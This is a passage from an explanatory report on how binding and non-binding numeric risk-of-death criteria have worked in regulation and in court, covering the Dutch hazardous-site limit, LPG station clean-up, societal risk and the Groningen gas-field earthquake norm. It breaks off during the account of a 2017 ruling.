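# Binding risk limits and non-binding risk guidance: how numeric safety criteria have held up in regulation and in court

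## What a numeric risk criterion is and how it can bind

A numeric risk criterion is a figure that a public authority uses to judge how much risk of death a dangerous activity may impose on people. Authorities use such figures for chemical plants, gas fields, nuclear reactors, rocket launches and cancer-causing substances. The figures are often similar, and one in a million is common, but their legal force varies much more. A Dutch municipality may not allow a home where a hazardous site imposes a yearly risk of death above one in a million. In Britain, the safety regulator normally stops asking for improvements below that same figure, but a company that exceeds it does not break the law by doing so.

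It is unclear whether binding or non-binding numbers protect people better. Neighbours can enforce a binding number in court, but industry and government have a motive to weaken it, because a project that fails it cannot go ahead. They have less reason to weaken a non-binding number, but they can ignore it more easily. Seven regimes offer evidence. The three European ones are the Dutch limit for hazardous sites, the earthquake norm for the Groningen gas field and the British tolerability levels. The four American ones are the limits on rocket launches, the limits on radiation doses, the cancer-risk numbers for air pollutants and food additives, and the safety goals for nuclear reactors. Their history also bears on the newer question of whether anyone should set such numbers for catastrophic risk from AI.

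### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a given activity kills one person, usually a hypothetical one, at a given place. RIVM, the Dutch national institute for public health and the environment, maintains the official calculation method for hazardous sites. The method assumes a person who stands outdoors at that place day and night, all year, without even clothing as protection against heat (RIVM, *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL*, 2026). This gives a higher risk than for an average resident, who spends about 90% of the time indoors.

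The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator of industrial and workplace safety, also uses what it calls hypothetical persons. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains that if only real people counted, an employer could keep each worker's exposure short by periodically dismissing and replacing the workforce, and then claim that the hazard needed no controls.

Because individual risk is calculated for a place, an analyst can compute it for an empty field and draw lines of equal risk on a map, like height contours. The map does not show how many people a single accident could kill. For that, regulators use societal risk (or group risk), the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least a given number of people. Analysts plot it as an F-N curve, with the number of deaths N on one axis and the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more on the other. The Danish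 Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (2009), a survey of practice in several European countries, treats the two measures as complements. A criterion for individual risk keeps homes out of the zone next to the site, while a criterion for societal risk covers crowded places just outside that zone, which a rare but very large accident could still reach.

### The risk at one house

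In its simplest form, the calculation multiplies three quantities:

individual risk = frequency of the accident × chance that it reaches the person × chance that it then kills

Suppose a tank of toxic gas has a 2 in 100,000 chance of failing each year. The cloud drifts over a particular house in 20% of failures and kills the occupant in half of those cases. The individual risk at the house is 0.00002 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.000002, or 2 in a million a year.

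A real assessment repeats this for every type of accident at the site and adds up the results. The Dutch method represents all the possible failures of an ordinary storage tank by three events: the tank bursts and empties at once, its whole contents run out in ten minutes, or it leaks through a 10-millimetre hole. Analysts use statistics on wind direction and strength to work out the chance that the cloud arrives. They calculate the chance of death with a probit function, a formula that estimates what share of people die at a given concentration.

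At 2 in a million, the house breaks a legal limit of 1 in a million. Under the British approach, it falls between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, the level at which HSE regards a risk to the public as unacceptable. In that range, HSE asks whether the operator could reasonably do more to reduce the risk. If the house were only proposed, HSE would examine the case more closely before advising the planning authority, but it would not automatically advise against building it.

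Now suppose the analyst assumes that the cloud kills a quarter of the people it reaches instead of half. The risk falls to 0.00002 × 0.2 × 0.25, exactly one in a million, and the house just meets the limit, although the tank and the weather haven't changed. The lower figure might come from toxicologists who have found the gas less deadly than they thought. It might also come from an official's decision to count the protection that the house's walls provide, which is a policy choice.

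The Danish survey reports that different teams of analysts can easily arrive at results that differ by a factor of 100, because they draw on different data about rare failures. One team could estimate the risk at the house as 2 in 10 million, well within the limit, and another as 2 in 100,000, above it. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2025) argues that a risk analysis should rest on facts and stay independent of the decision maker's preferences, and that the decision maker's attitude to risk should enter only afterwards. That separation is hard to maintain when several sets of inputs are defensible and the choice among them determines whether the house may stand.

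Dutch law prescribes the software and the failure rates for calculating risk, with no provision for using others. In Britain, HSE does the calculations for planning cases itself. Both arrangements make results comparable, which the Dutch regarded as more important than getting the absolute level right, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's survey. One drawback, the survey adds, is that with standard failure rates, a company that installs extra safety equipment can end up with the same calculated risk as one that has not.

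The tank example also shows why a second measure is useful. If the cloud covers twenty houses at once, each with one occupant, and kills ten of the occupants, each occupant still faces a risk of 2 in a million. The chance of an accident with ten deaths is 0.00002 × 0.2, or 4 in a million a year. If the cloud covers two hundred houses and kills a hundred people, the individual risk and the frequency of the accident stay the same, although ten times as many people die.

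Societal-risk criteria often reduce the allowed frequency of an accident faster than the death toll rises. The Danish survey found European practice converging on a line that starts at 1 in 1,000 a year for one death and falls by a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths. The limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths, which the twenty houses meet, and 1 in 10 million for a hundred deaths, which the two hundred houses exceed by a factor of 40.

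### Four degrees of legal force

A legal limit is a number in a statute, regulation or licence that nobody may exceed. Dutch planning law marks such limits with the phrase "in acht nemen" (observe). An authority must comply with any rule in that form, according to the *Instructieregel* page of IPLO, the Dutch government's information point for environmental law. A plan that allows the house at a risk of 2 in a million is therefore unlawful, however badly the town needs homes. Changing the number is up to whoever made the rule, which is parliament for a statute, the government or a minister for a regulation, and the regulator for a licence condition. A limit in a licence can thus bind a company while leaving the regulator free to rewrite it.

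A presumptive value normally decides the matter, but the authority may depart from it if it gives reasons. The Dutch phrase is "rekening houden met" (take into account), and IPLO's *Instructieregel* page on it uses the one-in-a-million figure as its example. That figure is binding for the house but only presumptive for less vulnerable buildings, so a sports hall could be built on the plot where the house could not, provided that the municipality weighs the interests and properly justifies its choice. The lawmaker who set a presumptive value can amend it in the usual way, but a local authority can also make it ineffective by repeatedly granting well-argued exceptions.

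Presumptions can also apply to companies. Under British health and safety law, if a prosecutor proves that an employer did not follow the relevant part of an Approved Code of Practice, the court can find the employer at fault unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in some other way.

A guidance value has no legal effect of its own. The regulator publishes it to inform judgement and can revise it by publishing another. HSE describes its numerical criteria as "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense", and an operator whose tank imposes 2 in a million on a neighbour has not breached them in any legal sense. The operator's legal duty is a different one, to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, which British practice shortens to ALARP. (ALARA, with "achievable" in place of "practicable", is the corresponding principle in radiation protection.)

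The meaning of ALARP comes from a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. A company may decline a safety measure only if it can prove that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If a cheap automatic valve would halve the leaks from the tank, the operator must fit it, whether the risk at the house is 2 in a million or half that. Burying the tank to protect one house might well be grossly disproportionate. HSE uses the number to help decide how hard to press the operator, but a court decides whether the operator has done enough.

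A screening level is a guidance value below which the regulator can normally stop looking for further risk reductions. One example is the British level of one in a million a year, which HSE calls broadly acceptable and can change as it can any other guidance. HSE scrutinises risks above the level more closely and usually doesn't pursue those below it. A risk below the level is not necessarily safe or lawful, however, because the operator's duty continues and HSE still expects reasonably practicable measures.

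Some criteria do not fit into one class. Until a new Dutch planning act took effect in 2024, societal risk in the Netherlands had no hard legal norm, only an "orientation value" that municipalities had some freedom in applying, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a note from the Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, a national network of safety experts. Municipalities still had to account for the risk and give reasons for exceeding the value, according to the Dutch legal site Omgevingsweb. This made the value close to a presumption. Under the new act they must still take societal risk into account, but they mainly use mapped zones in which a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could kill people indoors. HSE's planning advice also has more weight than its formal status suggests. HSE cannot refuse a permit, but government guidance told planning authorities not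 to override its advice against a development "without the most careful consideration".

### How a criterion weakens or hardens

After a government adopts a criterion, later decisions can weaken it. This erosion can happen in four ways. The most visible is changing the number. If a minister raises the criterion from one in a million to three in a million, the house with a risk of two in a million becomes lawful, and anyone who reads the regulation can see why.

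Changing the calculation can have the same effect without changing the published number, as halving the lethality did. The change may also be decided at a less senior level. The Dutch limit is in a government decree, but a state secretary can replace the prescribed calculation method by ministerial order. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat van 10 december 2024* (2024), one such order, introduced new versions of the calculation rules and the software from January 2025 and left the limit unchanged.

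Leaving the official formula unchanged can matter as much as changing it. RIVM reports that the ministry does not always prescribe new findings immediately, for example on the toxicity of substances, because they could affect land-use plans and oblige the authorities to deal with existing sites. If better data showed the gas to be twice as deadly, a house that met the limit under the old formula would still meet it until the official formula changed.

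If the gas really is less deadly, a revision that lowers the calculated risk corrects an error. A revision is erosion when it allows risks that the criterion used to stop, without new evidence that those risks are smaller. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of why the officials changed the method, which the records do not always provide.

A third route is to narrow the criterion's scope. A government can keep the number and the method but exempt some of the activities they covered, or grant waivers case by case. Rules for existing installations often work this way. The Dutch order of December 2024 let pipeline operators keep calculations they had made with the older versions, as long as the nature, size and location of the operation did not change. Such a clause may be reasonable, and whether it weakens protection depends on which version gives the stricter result. A criterion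 that was narrow from the start has not eroded. For example, at the time of the Danish survey, HSE's planning criteria applied to new buildings near existing plants but not to the approval of the plants themselves.

Finally, a limit can stop binding while the rule still stands, if the authorities stop checking it or stop acting on what they find. Dutch policy in the 1980s had two figures for individual risk, one in a million a year for each activity and 1 in 100,000 a year for all activities together. The intention was to test against both, but according to RIVM, the authorities tested only the figure for each activity. They assumed that nobody was exposed to more than ten sources of risk, so meeting that figure would ensure that the combined one was met too. Later decrees contain only the figure for each activity.

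A guidance value can also gain force over time, when a regulator writes it into licences, when planning authorities treat advice based on it as decisive, or when a court adopts it as the measure of reasonable conduct. HSE gives the example of pottery glazes containing raw lead, which had poisoned workers. Manufacturers developed glazes with less lead or less soluble lead, their use became accepted good practice, and the government then made it compulsory. A criterion that starts with no legal force may therefore end up stricter in effect than one that starts as a limit and loses force.

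### What happens in court

How a criterion performs in litigation depends on who can sue over it, on what ground, and what the court then does. If the criterion is a legal limit, a neighbour can argue that the risk exceeds it, or an operator can argue that it does not, and a court that finds a breach can strike down the permit. The harder dispute is usually about how the risk was calculated. According to RIVM, one declared purpose of standardising the Dutch method was to move arguments about whether the method is correct from individual permit applications to the national level. The regulations have no provision for an operator to use its own figure if it believes that its tank fails less often than the official rate, or for a neighbour to do so if they believe it fails more often.

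When a risk value is presumptive, the dispute is about how well the authority justified departing from it. In the Netherlands, the duty to justify a departure comes from article 3:46 of the General Administrative Law Act, according to *Infographic Instructieregels Bkl* from the legal publisher Schulinck. A claimant can argue that the municipality gave poor reasons without having to prove that the sports hall is too dangerous. A win on that ground may be only temporary, because the municipality can take the same decision again with better reasons.

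Guidance values and screening levels are less useful to a claimant, because exceeding them is not unlawful in itself. The claim has to rest on some other duty. In Britain that is normally the duty to do what is reasonably practicable, which the courts assess by looking at all the circumstances of the case. A company can therefore win or lose whether or not it has met HSE's number.

A lack of court judgments on a numeric criterion may mean that everybody accepts the number, or that nobody affected by it has the right to sue.

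## The Dutch limit on individual risk near hazardous sites

Dutch authorities long assessed the same chemical plants and filling stations against criteria for both individual and societal risk. Individual risk has had a legal limit since 2004, but societal risk had only a non-binding orientation value until the 2024 reform. The same ministry set both criteria, and analysts calculated both risks from the same accident data, so comparing the two is a better test of the effect of legal force than most comparisons between countries.

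### Twenty years without legal force

Both numbers originated in policy on liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), then a common car fuel in the Netherlands. A government paper of 1984 set norms for the individual and societal risk of LPG activities, and an annex to the national environmental plan of 1989 developed them into a general approach to hazardous sites. The figure of one in a million came from abroad. *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008), a doctoral thesis on Dutch industrial and flood safety, follows earlier research that traced the figure to a cancer study by two researchers who needed a measure of negligible risk. American regulators adopted it, and its use spread from there. Jongejan notes that it is roughly 1% of the yearly death rate in the age group least likely to die.

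For twenty years these norms were policy objectives for the provinces and municipalities that issued permits and zoning plans. Judges used them as a starting point when reviewing the reasoning behind a decision, but the government admitted in the explanatory note in Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004) that it was far from settled whether they were binding. A municipality that licensed an LPG station also had to keep it a set distance from homes, but did not have to keep new homes that distance from the station.

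In 1993 the environment minister told parliament that a decree would follow as soon as possible, but it took eleven years. Much of that time went into deciding which level of government should set the norms, when others might depart from them, and how far a limit should constrain land-use planning. On 13 May 2000, a fireworks store exploded in a densely populated part of Enschede and killed more than twenty people. The cabinet promised a draft before the end of 2001, and the decree, known as Bevi, took effect on 27 October 2004. It did not cover fireworks stores, which came under a separate decree based on the effects of an explosion instead of its probability.

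### The buildings it protects

Article 6 of Bevi sets the limit for vulnerable buildings at 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) a year. It covers existing buildings and unbuilt ones that a zoning plan allows.

Vulnerable buildings include most homes, as well as schools, hospitals, nursing homes and day-care centres. Offices and hotels with more than 1,500 square metres of floor space also count, as do campsites where more than fifty people stay for several days and large shopping complexes that include a supermarket. Smaller offices, hotels and shops belong to a second, less vulnerable group, along with restaurants, sports halls, swimming pools, factories, and scattered homes at a density of no more than two per hectare.

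For the second group, one in a million is only a presumptive value. An authority needs "weighty" reasons to exceed it. The government left "weighty" undefined because it wanted local authorities to take responsibility for departures. One example it gave was a town wanting to fill a small gap in a built-up area.

The draft decree had gone further and set a binding limit for both groups. The LPG trade association objected and asked for 1 in 100,000 for less vulnerable buildings. After advice from the Council of State, which reviews draft legislation and is also the country's highest general administrative court, the government turned the limit for those buildings into a target. It refused to add a looser limit as a backstop because it feared that authorities would come to regard that limit as safe enough.

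The successor rules under the Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, keep the limit at one in a million. They also have a separate category for very vulnerable buildings, which a municipal policy in Gemeenteblad (2026) defines as buildings for people who cannot reach safety in time on their own.

### What a breach does to a permit or a plan

Bevi places its duties on public authorities. A company whose site exceeds the limit has therefore not broken the decree, but it may lose its permit or fail to get one. The authority must refuse a permit if the site would expose a vulnerable building to a risk of more than one in a million a year and no permit condition can bring the risk down to that limit. Zoning plans must meet the same limit, which closed the gap that had let homes be built closer to LPG stations.

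Several other exceptions to the limit remained. A municipality could approve homes where the risk was as high as 1 in 100,000 if enforceable conditions ensured that it would fall to 1 in 1,000,000 within three years. Authorities could also draw a fixed safety contour around an industrial area. Inside the contour, the limit did not apply to buildings with a functional link to the area.

The most serious gap concerned old zoning plans. The limit applied only when an authority took one of the decisions listed in the decree, and granting an ordinary building permit was not one of them. If a plan was missing or out of date, or itself allowed homes too close to a site, the municipality could not refuse a building permit on safety grounds. According to research that the government cited in Staatsblad, about half the plans were out of date in 85% of the municipalities examined. The government promised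 to amend the law so that municipalities would test such permit applications directly against the limit.

### The clean-up of existing sites

A limit that applied only to new decisions would have left thousands of existing homes where they were. Bevi therefore also set deadlines for existing sites, but only for vulnerable buildings.

| Yearly risk from an existing site | Vulnerable building | Less vulnerable building |
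|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Reduce within three years | Reasonable improvements, no deadline |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Reduce to 1 in a million by 1 January 2010 | Reasonable improvements, no deadline |
| Below 1 in a million | No action | No action |

The government exempted existing less vulnerable buildings because it thought the cost was disproportionate. If the 2010 deadline proved unworkable for other existing buildings, the minister could extend it or freeze the risk at its current level, provided that the risk was no higher than 1 in 100,000, the operator had taken all reasonable measures, and a weighty interest required the exception.

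Almost all the urgent cases, where the individual risk was above 1 in 100,000, were LPG stations in towns. The main danger comes from the road tanker that refills the station's underground tank, so the distance from the filling point matters most. A station was an urgent case if a home was closer than 25 metres to the filling point or 15 metres to the tank. The first estimates were of 40 to 50 such stations. A closer look in 2003 found nearly 200, and the government set aside up to €30 million to close or move them.

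The procedure was a buy-out in which the municipality withdrew the part of the permit that covered LPG, an independent bureau advised on the operator's loss, and the ministry reimbursed the municipality. Compensation covered only the LPG share of the business, because the station could still sell petrol and diesel.

The environment ministry's inspectorate checked on progress in 2006. According to VROM-Inspectie's *Sanering LPG-tankstations*, a survey had listed 253 suspect stations, and by May of that year the ministry had recorded compensation for 43. Inspectors visited all 43 and found that 41 had stopped selling LPG. Payments to the other two were on hold. The inspectors also visited 38 stations about which municipalities had supplied no information. Five no longer sold LPG and seventeen met the distances, but sixteen were urgent cases. Nearly all the municipalities concerned knew this,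 but none had taken concrete action. The binding limit required them to act, though the deadline was still more than a year away.

The second deadline was a much larger problem. About 550 of the country's 2,200 LPG stations had vulnerable buildings inside the one-in-a-million contour, some 3,650 buildings in total, mostly homes. The government estimated that ending LPG sales at all 550 would cost about €110 million. The problem was smaller at other sites. For example, removing about 100 homes near major chemical plants would cost some €18 million, and at Hengelo the government expected to solve the problem through an agreement to relocate chlorine production.

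In June 2005 the ministry reached a covenant with the LPG industry that shifted the cost to the industry. The industry would fit every tanker with a heat-resistant coating and a better filling hose before 2010. Any station that still failed would stop selling LPG or move its filling point at the industry's expense, according to Staatscourant (2005). In return, the ministry would reduce the required distances, because safer tankers meant smaller risk contours.

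### When the contour moves and the limit stands still

For more than 90% of the sites under Bevi, the authority applied a distance from a table in a ministerial regulation in place of the risk limit, and no one calculated the risk of the individual site. In 2004 the required distance from the filling point to the nearest home was 45 metres for a station selling up to 1,000 cubic metres of LPG a year and 110 metres for one selling up to 1,500. RIVM and the research institute TNO had calculated these distances from a standard risk analysis. Revising the table therefore changed how close homes could be to a site, even though the limit in the decree remained one in a million.

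The remaining sites, such as large chemical plants, each needed their own risk analysis. RIVM had found in 2001 that the models then in official use could give very different results when a single substance dominated the risk. These differences mattered more under a legal limit than under a policy objective, because they could decide whether a factory got its permit. Provinces and municipalities therefore pressed for one method. The first regulation referred to an official handbook of models and failure rates. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency reports that authorities had to use the results of a single program from 1 January 2008. An analyst assessing an LPG station in the village of Vlierden two years later used version 6.54 of that program, Safeti-NL, with RIVM's instructions for LPG stations (*Risicoanalyse LPG tankstation Vlierdenseweg 232 te Vlierden* (2010)).

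If a change in the calculation method put the risk to a home above 1 in 100,000, Bevi gave the authority three years to act. If the new figure was above 1 in a million, the authority had five years, which the government had extended from a shorter period after the employers' federation objected. If the new figure was lower than the old one, the company could apply to use the difference to expand. Dutch environmental law normally protects quality that is better than the norm, but the decree excluded that principle because it would have stopped every expansion near a home. The risk to a home could therefore lawfully rise tenfold, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million.

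Until 2010 existing LPG stations had shorter distances to meet than new ones, because the regulation already counted the safety measures that the industry had promised (*Risicoanalyse tankstation LPG*). Some homes therefore met the limit on paper before every tanker had its coating. The shorter distances also affected the urgent clean-up of the sixteen neglected stations. At nine of them the plan was to move the filling point, but the work was generally waiting for the new table so that one move would satisfy both deadlines.

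In 2010 an advisory council on hazardous substances criticised the calculation methods. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer (2010), the lower house of parliament, the minister saw no urgent need to change them, partly because doubts about the method should not delay the clean-up still under way. In a second answer to the Tweede Kamer (2010), the minister's first impression was that people near LPG stations were not demonstrably in more danger than previously thought, though the minister had not yet finished studying the council's report. There may have been good technical grounds for keeping the method, but the concern about delaying the clean-up shows that a legal limit also creates a reason to keep it that is unrelated to its accuracy.

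The government later acknowledged that it had misjudged what international rules meant for the coating and could not deliver the smaller contours it had promised in the 2005 agreement. It did so in a consultation on Internetconsultatie.nl, the official site for comments on draft rules. It withdrew a draft decree on LPG stations and kept the larger distances, although Dutch tankers already had the coating in practice. The few existing stations that could not meet those distances would get a separate solution. The government later proposed shortening the distances, arguing that the existing rules required closures that safety did not justify. A new agreement with the industry in Staatscourant (2016) referred to the original promise.

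A coated tanker withstands a fire for longer, so a smaller contour can reflect a smaller risk, and this episode was not entirely erosion. The weakness is that the calculation depends on the coating being there. According to RIVM's *Effect van risicoreducerende maatregelen op het plaatsgebonden risico van LPG-tankstations*, its standard calculations assumed both the coating and the improved hose. If an uncoated tanker makes the delivery, the homes nearby face more risk than the table implies.

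### Societal risk: from orientation value to attention area

The orientation value was the same line on the F-N graph that European practice was converging on. It means that accidents with N or more deaths should happen no more often than 0.001/N² times a year, or 1 in a billion per year for a thousand or more deaths.

Jongejan points out that the government first set this limit for LPG stations and later applied it to all major hazardous sites, although a chemical complex differs greatly from a filling station in size and in the cost of making it safer.

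The tank of toxic gas near the two hundred houses could meet the legal limit on individual risk and still exceed the orientation value. Suppose that it fails a quarter as often as before. Each occupant now faces a risk of 1 in 2 million a year, half the legal limit. The chance of an accident that kills a hundred people is 1 in a million a year, ten times the orientation value of 1 in 10 million. The municipality could still approve the houses if it explained why. A real LPG station similarly had no homes inside its one-in-a-million contour but exceeded the orientation value. The coating and restricted delivery hours reduced the excess but did not eliminate it.

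The provinces asked for a statutory target value for societal risk. The government declined because it is hard to establish whether a particular zoning plan complies with such a value. Societal risk depends on how many people will live and work across a whole area, which also makes a limit difficult to enforce. In Staatsblad, the government compared the orientation value to a marker post, meaning that it could not block a project. The cabinet first promised to decide by 2003 whether to put a value into law, then postponed the decision to 2005, and no legal limit followed.

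The law did require the municipality to account for the risk of a zoning plan. The municipality had to report how many people were in the area and how the societal risk compared with the orientation value. It also had to discuss lower-risk alternatives and say whether people could escape and rescuers could reach them. The regional fire service had a right to advise first. An objector could argue in court that the municipality had not met these requirements, but the law set no numeric limit on societal risk that the court could use to forbid the houses.

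The orientation value for societal risk had no statutory force, but it still had practical consequences in the LPG clean-up. In 2003 the ministry gave priority to stations that had a societal-risk problem as well as an individual-risk one, and it dropped that condition only when it had enough money for all of them. Under the 2005 covenant, a station that failed the orientation value had to stop selling LPG or move its filling point, just like one that failed the legal limit. The industry had agreed to this in exchange for smaller distances.

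In January 2024 the new planning act replaced the orientation value with mapped zones called attention areas. Their boundaries depend on how far the effects of an accident reach, and a municipality that plans buildings inside one must consider how to protect the people there. It can, for example, require construction that withstands heat or blast. Unlike an F-N curve, an attention area can be drawn on a zoning map, which solves the practical problem the government had identified twenty years earlier. But the change also removes a common numerical standard. An objector could once show that a plan exceeded the orientation value tenfold, but the dispute is now about whether the municipality adequately considered how to protect people.

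The individual limit, by contrast, kept the same numeric value through the reform. It avoided the planning problem that counted against a societal limit because its contour could always be drawn on a map. Being easier to use helped it survive, and its legal force may have helped too.

### Arguments for and against the limit

The government wanted a legal limit mainly to provide certainty. Under the old policy, residents could not be sure that a court would enforce the norm, and operators could not be sure that the municipality would keep homes away from their sites. The decree made the position clearer for both. But the older norms already had some legal effect. They were public and judges used them, so owners who had invested near a hazardous site could have foreseen restrictions, and the government therefore expected to pay them little compensation.

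The second argument is equal protection. The national environmental plan that preceded Bevi promised citizens a minimum level of safety around their homes, however valuable the nearby factory. Bevi did not fully keep this promise, because it applied the limit to terraced houses but only the target value to isolated farmhouses. The government justified special protection for homes on the grounds that people are there day and night, but this is equally true of farmhouses. The different treatment must therefore rest on cost or on the number of people nearby, and the number of people nearby is a matter of societal risk.

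Whether safety distances apply can also depend on who controls the source of the risk. Some holiday parks heat their bungalows from a shared propane tank. The Council of State's judicial division has held that if the bungalow owners jointly control the tank, the park and the tank form a single establishment. The bungalows are then part of the source of the risk, so they do not count as vulnerable buildings. If the park's operator controls the tank, the bungalows count as homes and the safety distances apply. The distinction has some logic, since joint owners can decide to remove their tank, but the physical danger is the same in both cases.

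Critics of a uniform limit point to its cost, which can be roughly calculated from the government's own estimates. Removing 100 homes near chemical plants for €18 million works out at €180,000 a home. If three people live in each home at a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, the highest level that the decree allowed to continue until 2010, the expected number of deaths per home over fifty years is 3 × 0.00001 × 50 = 0.0015. Removal then costs about €120 million per death avoided. Closing the 550 LPG stations would have cost about €30,000 for each building it protected, or €20 million per death avoided on the same assumptions. Both figures are well above the few million euros at which governments usually value a prevented death. Most of these homes probably faced a lower risk, which would make the cost per death avoided even higher.

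The calculation leaves out injuries, damage, and the benefit to people in less vulnerable buildings. Including these might narrow the gap, but is unlikely to close it for the chemical plants. A better reply is that the limit was meant to stop a few households from bearing a large risk for everyone else's benefit, not to buy the most safety for the money. Jongejan, who judges policy by its costs and benefits, draws a similar distinction. He argues that societal-risk criteria are about efficiency and should ideally differ where the cost of reducing risk differs, and that pressing for uniform ones confuses efficiency with equity. That objection is much weaker against a uniform limit on individual risk, because the aim there is equity.

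The decree also reduced the cost of the limit in practice. It favoured safety measures at the source over demolition, and the minister could grant exceptions where the cost to society was unacceptable. Cleaning up LPG stations became cheaper for the state once the industry agreed to pay for it. But each of these arrangements made the limit less uniform or less immediate, so they reduced the objection about cost partly by giving up some of the certainty and equality that justified a limit.

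The other objection is false precision. When competent analysts can differ by a factor of 100, distinguishing a risk of 0.9 in a million from one of 1.1 in a million has little scientific meaning. The usual reply is that the law needs a line somewhere, and that a prescribed method treats like cases alike. Where a table sets the distance, a neighbour can check compliance by measuring it. This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't make the risk estimates more accurate. Standardisation can also make a mistake more serious, because an error in the table for LPG stations is repeated at every station in the country.

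## The Groningen gas field and its earthquake safety norm

In 2015 the Dutch government set a norm for the earthquake risk that gas extraction could impose on people in Groningen, a province in the north-east. The norm allowed a yearly chance of death of one in 100,000, ten times its limit for hazardous sites. The government announced the figure in letters to parliament rather than in a decree. Unlike the limit for hazardous sites, the norm soon became the subject of major lawsuits.

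### How gas extraction causes earthquakes

The Groningen gas lies about three kilometres down in porous sandstone, where its pressure helps carry the weight of the rock above. Extracting the gas lowers the pressure, and the sandstone compacts unevenly, which puts stress on old faults until they slip. The resulting earthquakes are small by international standards, but they are shallow, and the brick houses above were not built to withstand them.

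The Nederlandse Aardolie Maatschappij (NAM), a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, began extracting gas from the Groningen field in 1963. The first recorded Dutch earthquake caused by gas extraction struck near Assen in 1986. By mid-2015 there had been more than 1,100, about 750 of them in the Groningen field, according to Commissie-Meijdam's *Eerste advies* (2015), the first report of a government advisory committee. For years the companies and authorities involved treated the tremors as a source of property damage and regarded the danger to people as negligible.

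On 16 August 2012, an earthquake of magnitude 3.6 struck near the village of Huizinge. Seismologists had previously put the statistical maximum at 3.9, but after the earthquake they were no longer sure of that figure. Gas production nevertheless rose to 53.9 billion cubic metres in 2013, which in the committee's view seriously damaged public trust.

Cutting production was the quickest way to reduce the danger, but its effects were hard to predict. SodM (2015), the state regulator of mines, warned that a sharp cut around the village of Loppersum, in the centre of the earthquake area, would bring only a temporary benefit. Earlier that year SodM had found that changes in production affect the number of earthquakes within three or four months, much sooner than had been assumed.

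Practical constraints also limited how fast production could fall. Groningen gas contains a lot of nitrogen, and household boilers and cookers in the Netherlands and parts of Germany, Belgium and France could burn only gas of that quality. Other gas had to be diluted with nitrogen first, and there were too few plants to do this.

### Why one in 100,000

By January 2015, studies of the risk contradicted one another, and the national government, the province and nine municipalities agreed to ask an independent committee for advice. The order that set up the committee gave it a purely advisory task (Staatscourant, 2015). It became known as the Meijdam committee, after its chair, Henry Meijdam.

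The committee started from the principle that living in Groningen should be as safe as living anywhere else in the country. It recommended a yearly individual risk of one in 100,000 for new buildings. For existing buildings, it would temporarily accept a risk of up to one in 10,000. Its second report, Commissie-Meijdam's *Omgaan met hazard- en risicoberekeningen in het belang van handelingsperspectief voor Groningen* (2015), made clear that existing buildings also had to reach one in 100,000 eventually. The committee left the deadline to the authorities but noted that five years was customary in construction.

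The figure came from earlier work by a steering group on earthquake-resistant building. The group reasoned that a person's yearly chance of dying in an accident is around one in 10,000, and that people expect to be safer at home than outdoors. The usual norm for existing structures was therefore one in 100,000, which the dikes around Dutch polders also had to meet.

The principle of equal treatment does not by itself determine this number, because Dutch people were already subject to at least two standards, one in 100,000 for storms and floods and one in a million for chemical plants. The committee classed gas earthquakes with storms, which also kill people by bringing down buildings. But gas earthquakes also resemble chemical accidents, since both result from a company's pursuit of profit.

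The committee also argued against setting a stricter norm to cover uncertainty in the models. Such a norm would force intrusive building work on people whose homes might already be safe enough, and would use money that residents might prefer to spend on something else. The committee noted that this argument applies only once everyone has the basic level of safety.

The final report, Commissie-Meijdam's *Handelingsperspectief voor Groningen* (2015), said that buildings with a risk above one in 10,000 should have priority, or that their occupants should be able to sell and leave. It also said that analysts should first calculate a building's risk and then adjust it for the time a person spends there. Suppose someone who never left a house would face a yearly risk of 1.2 in 100,000 from it. A resident who is at home 80% of the time faces 0.96 in 100,000 from the house, plus any risk at work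 or school. The house fails the norm, but the resident's total risk may still be within it.

For accidents with many victims, the committee proposed a separate study of crowded and special buildings instead of a numeric criterion for societal risk. NAM had calculated the societal risk, but SodM complained that the results did not show where a large number of deaths was most likely.

### From advice to ministerial policy

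The minister of economic affairs told parliament about the proposed norm in a letter of 3 November, *Gaswinning Groningen-veld* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2015). That letter and a second one in December made the norm ministerial policy, which gave it roughly the force of a presumptive value under Dutch administrative law.

The courts began to cut production before the norm was in place. In April 2015, a judge of the Council of State (Raad van State) suspended most extraction around Loppersum (Raad van State, press release *Voorlopig geen gaswinning in en rond Loppersum*, 2015). On 18 November, the court annulled the minister's consent to NAM's extraction plan because the minister had not properly explained why production could not go below 33 billion cubic metres a year. It set a temporary ceiling of 27 billion, and the cabinet decided to keep that ceiling, as set out in the December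 letter *Gaswinning* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2015).

NAM used the new norm in its next extraction plan, of April 2016. It calculated that at 21, 27 or 33 billion cubic metres a year, everyone's risk would be below one in 10,000 and most people's would be below one in 100,000. Strengthening 5,000 or more buildings would bring the rest below the norm. NAM proposed to start at 27 billion, with room to go up to 33 billion later.

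By the company's own calculations, it could have produced more gas than the court had just allowed and still met the norm. The minister refused, saying the calculations were too uncertain. In September 2016 the minister set the ceiling at 24 billion cubic metres, because SodM expected no more earthquakes at that level than in 2015. In May 2017, after the number of tremors around Loppersum had risen again, the minister lowered it to 21.6 billion.

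### The 2017 ruling: a minister who would not apply the norm

More than twenty parties appealed, including residents, municipalities and the province. They argued that the minister knew too little about the risk to approve five years of extraction. NAM, by contrast, objected that the minister had wrongly abandoned a policy based on calculated risk in order to cut production further.

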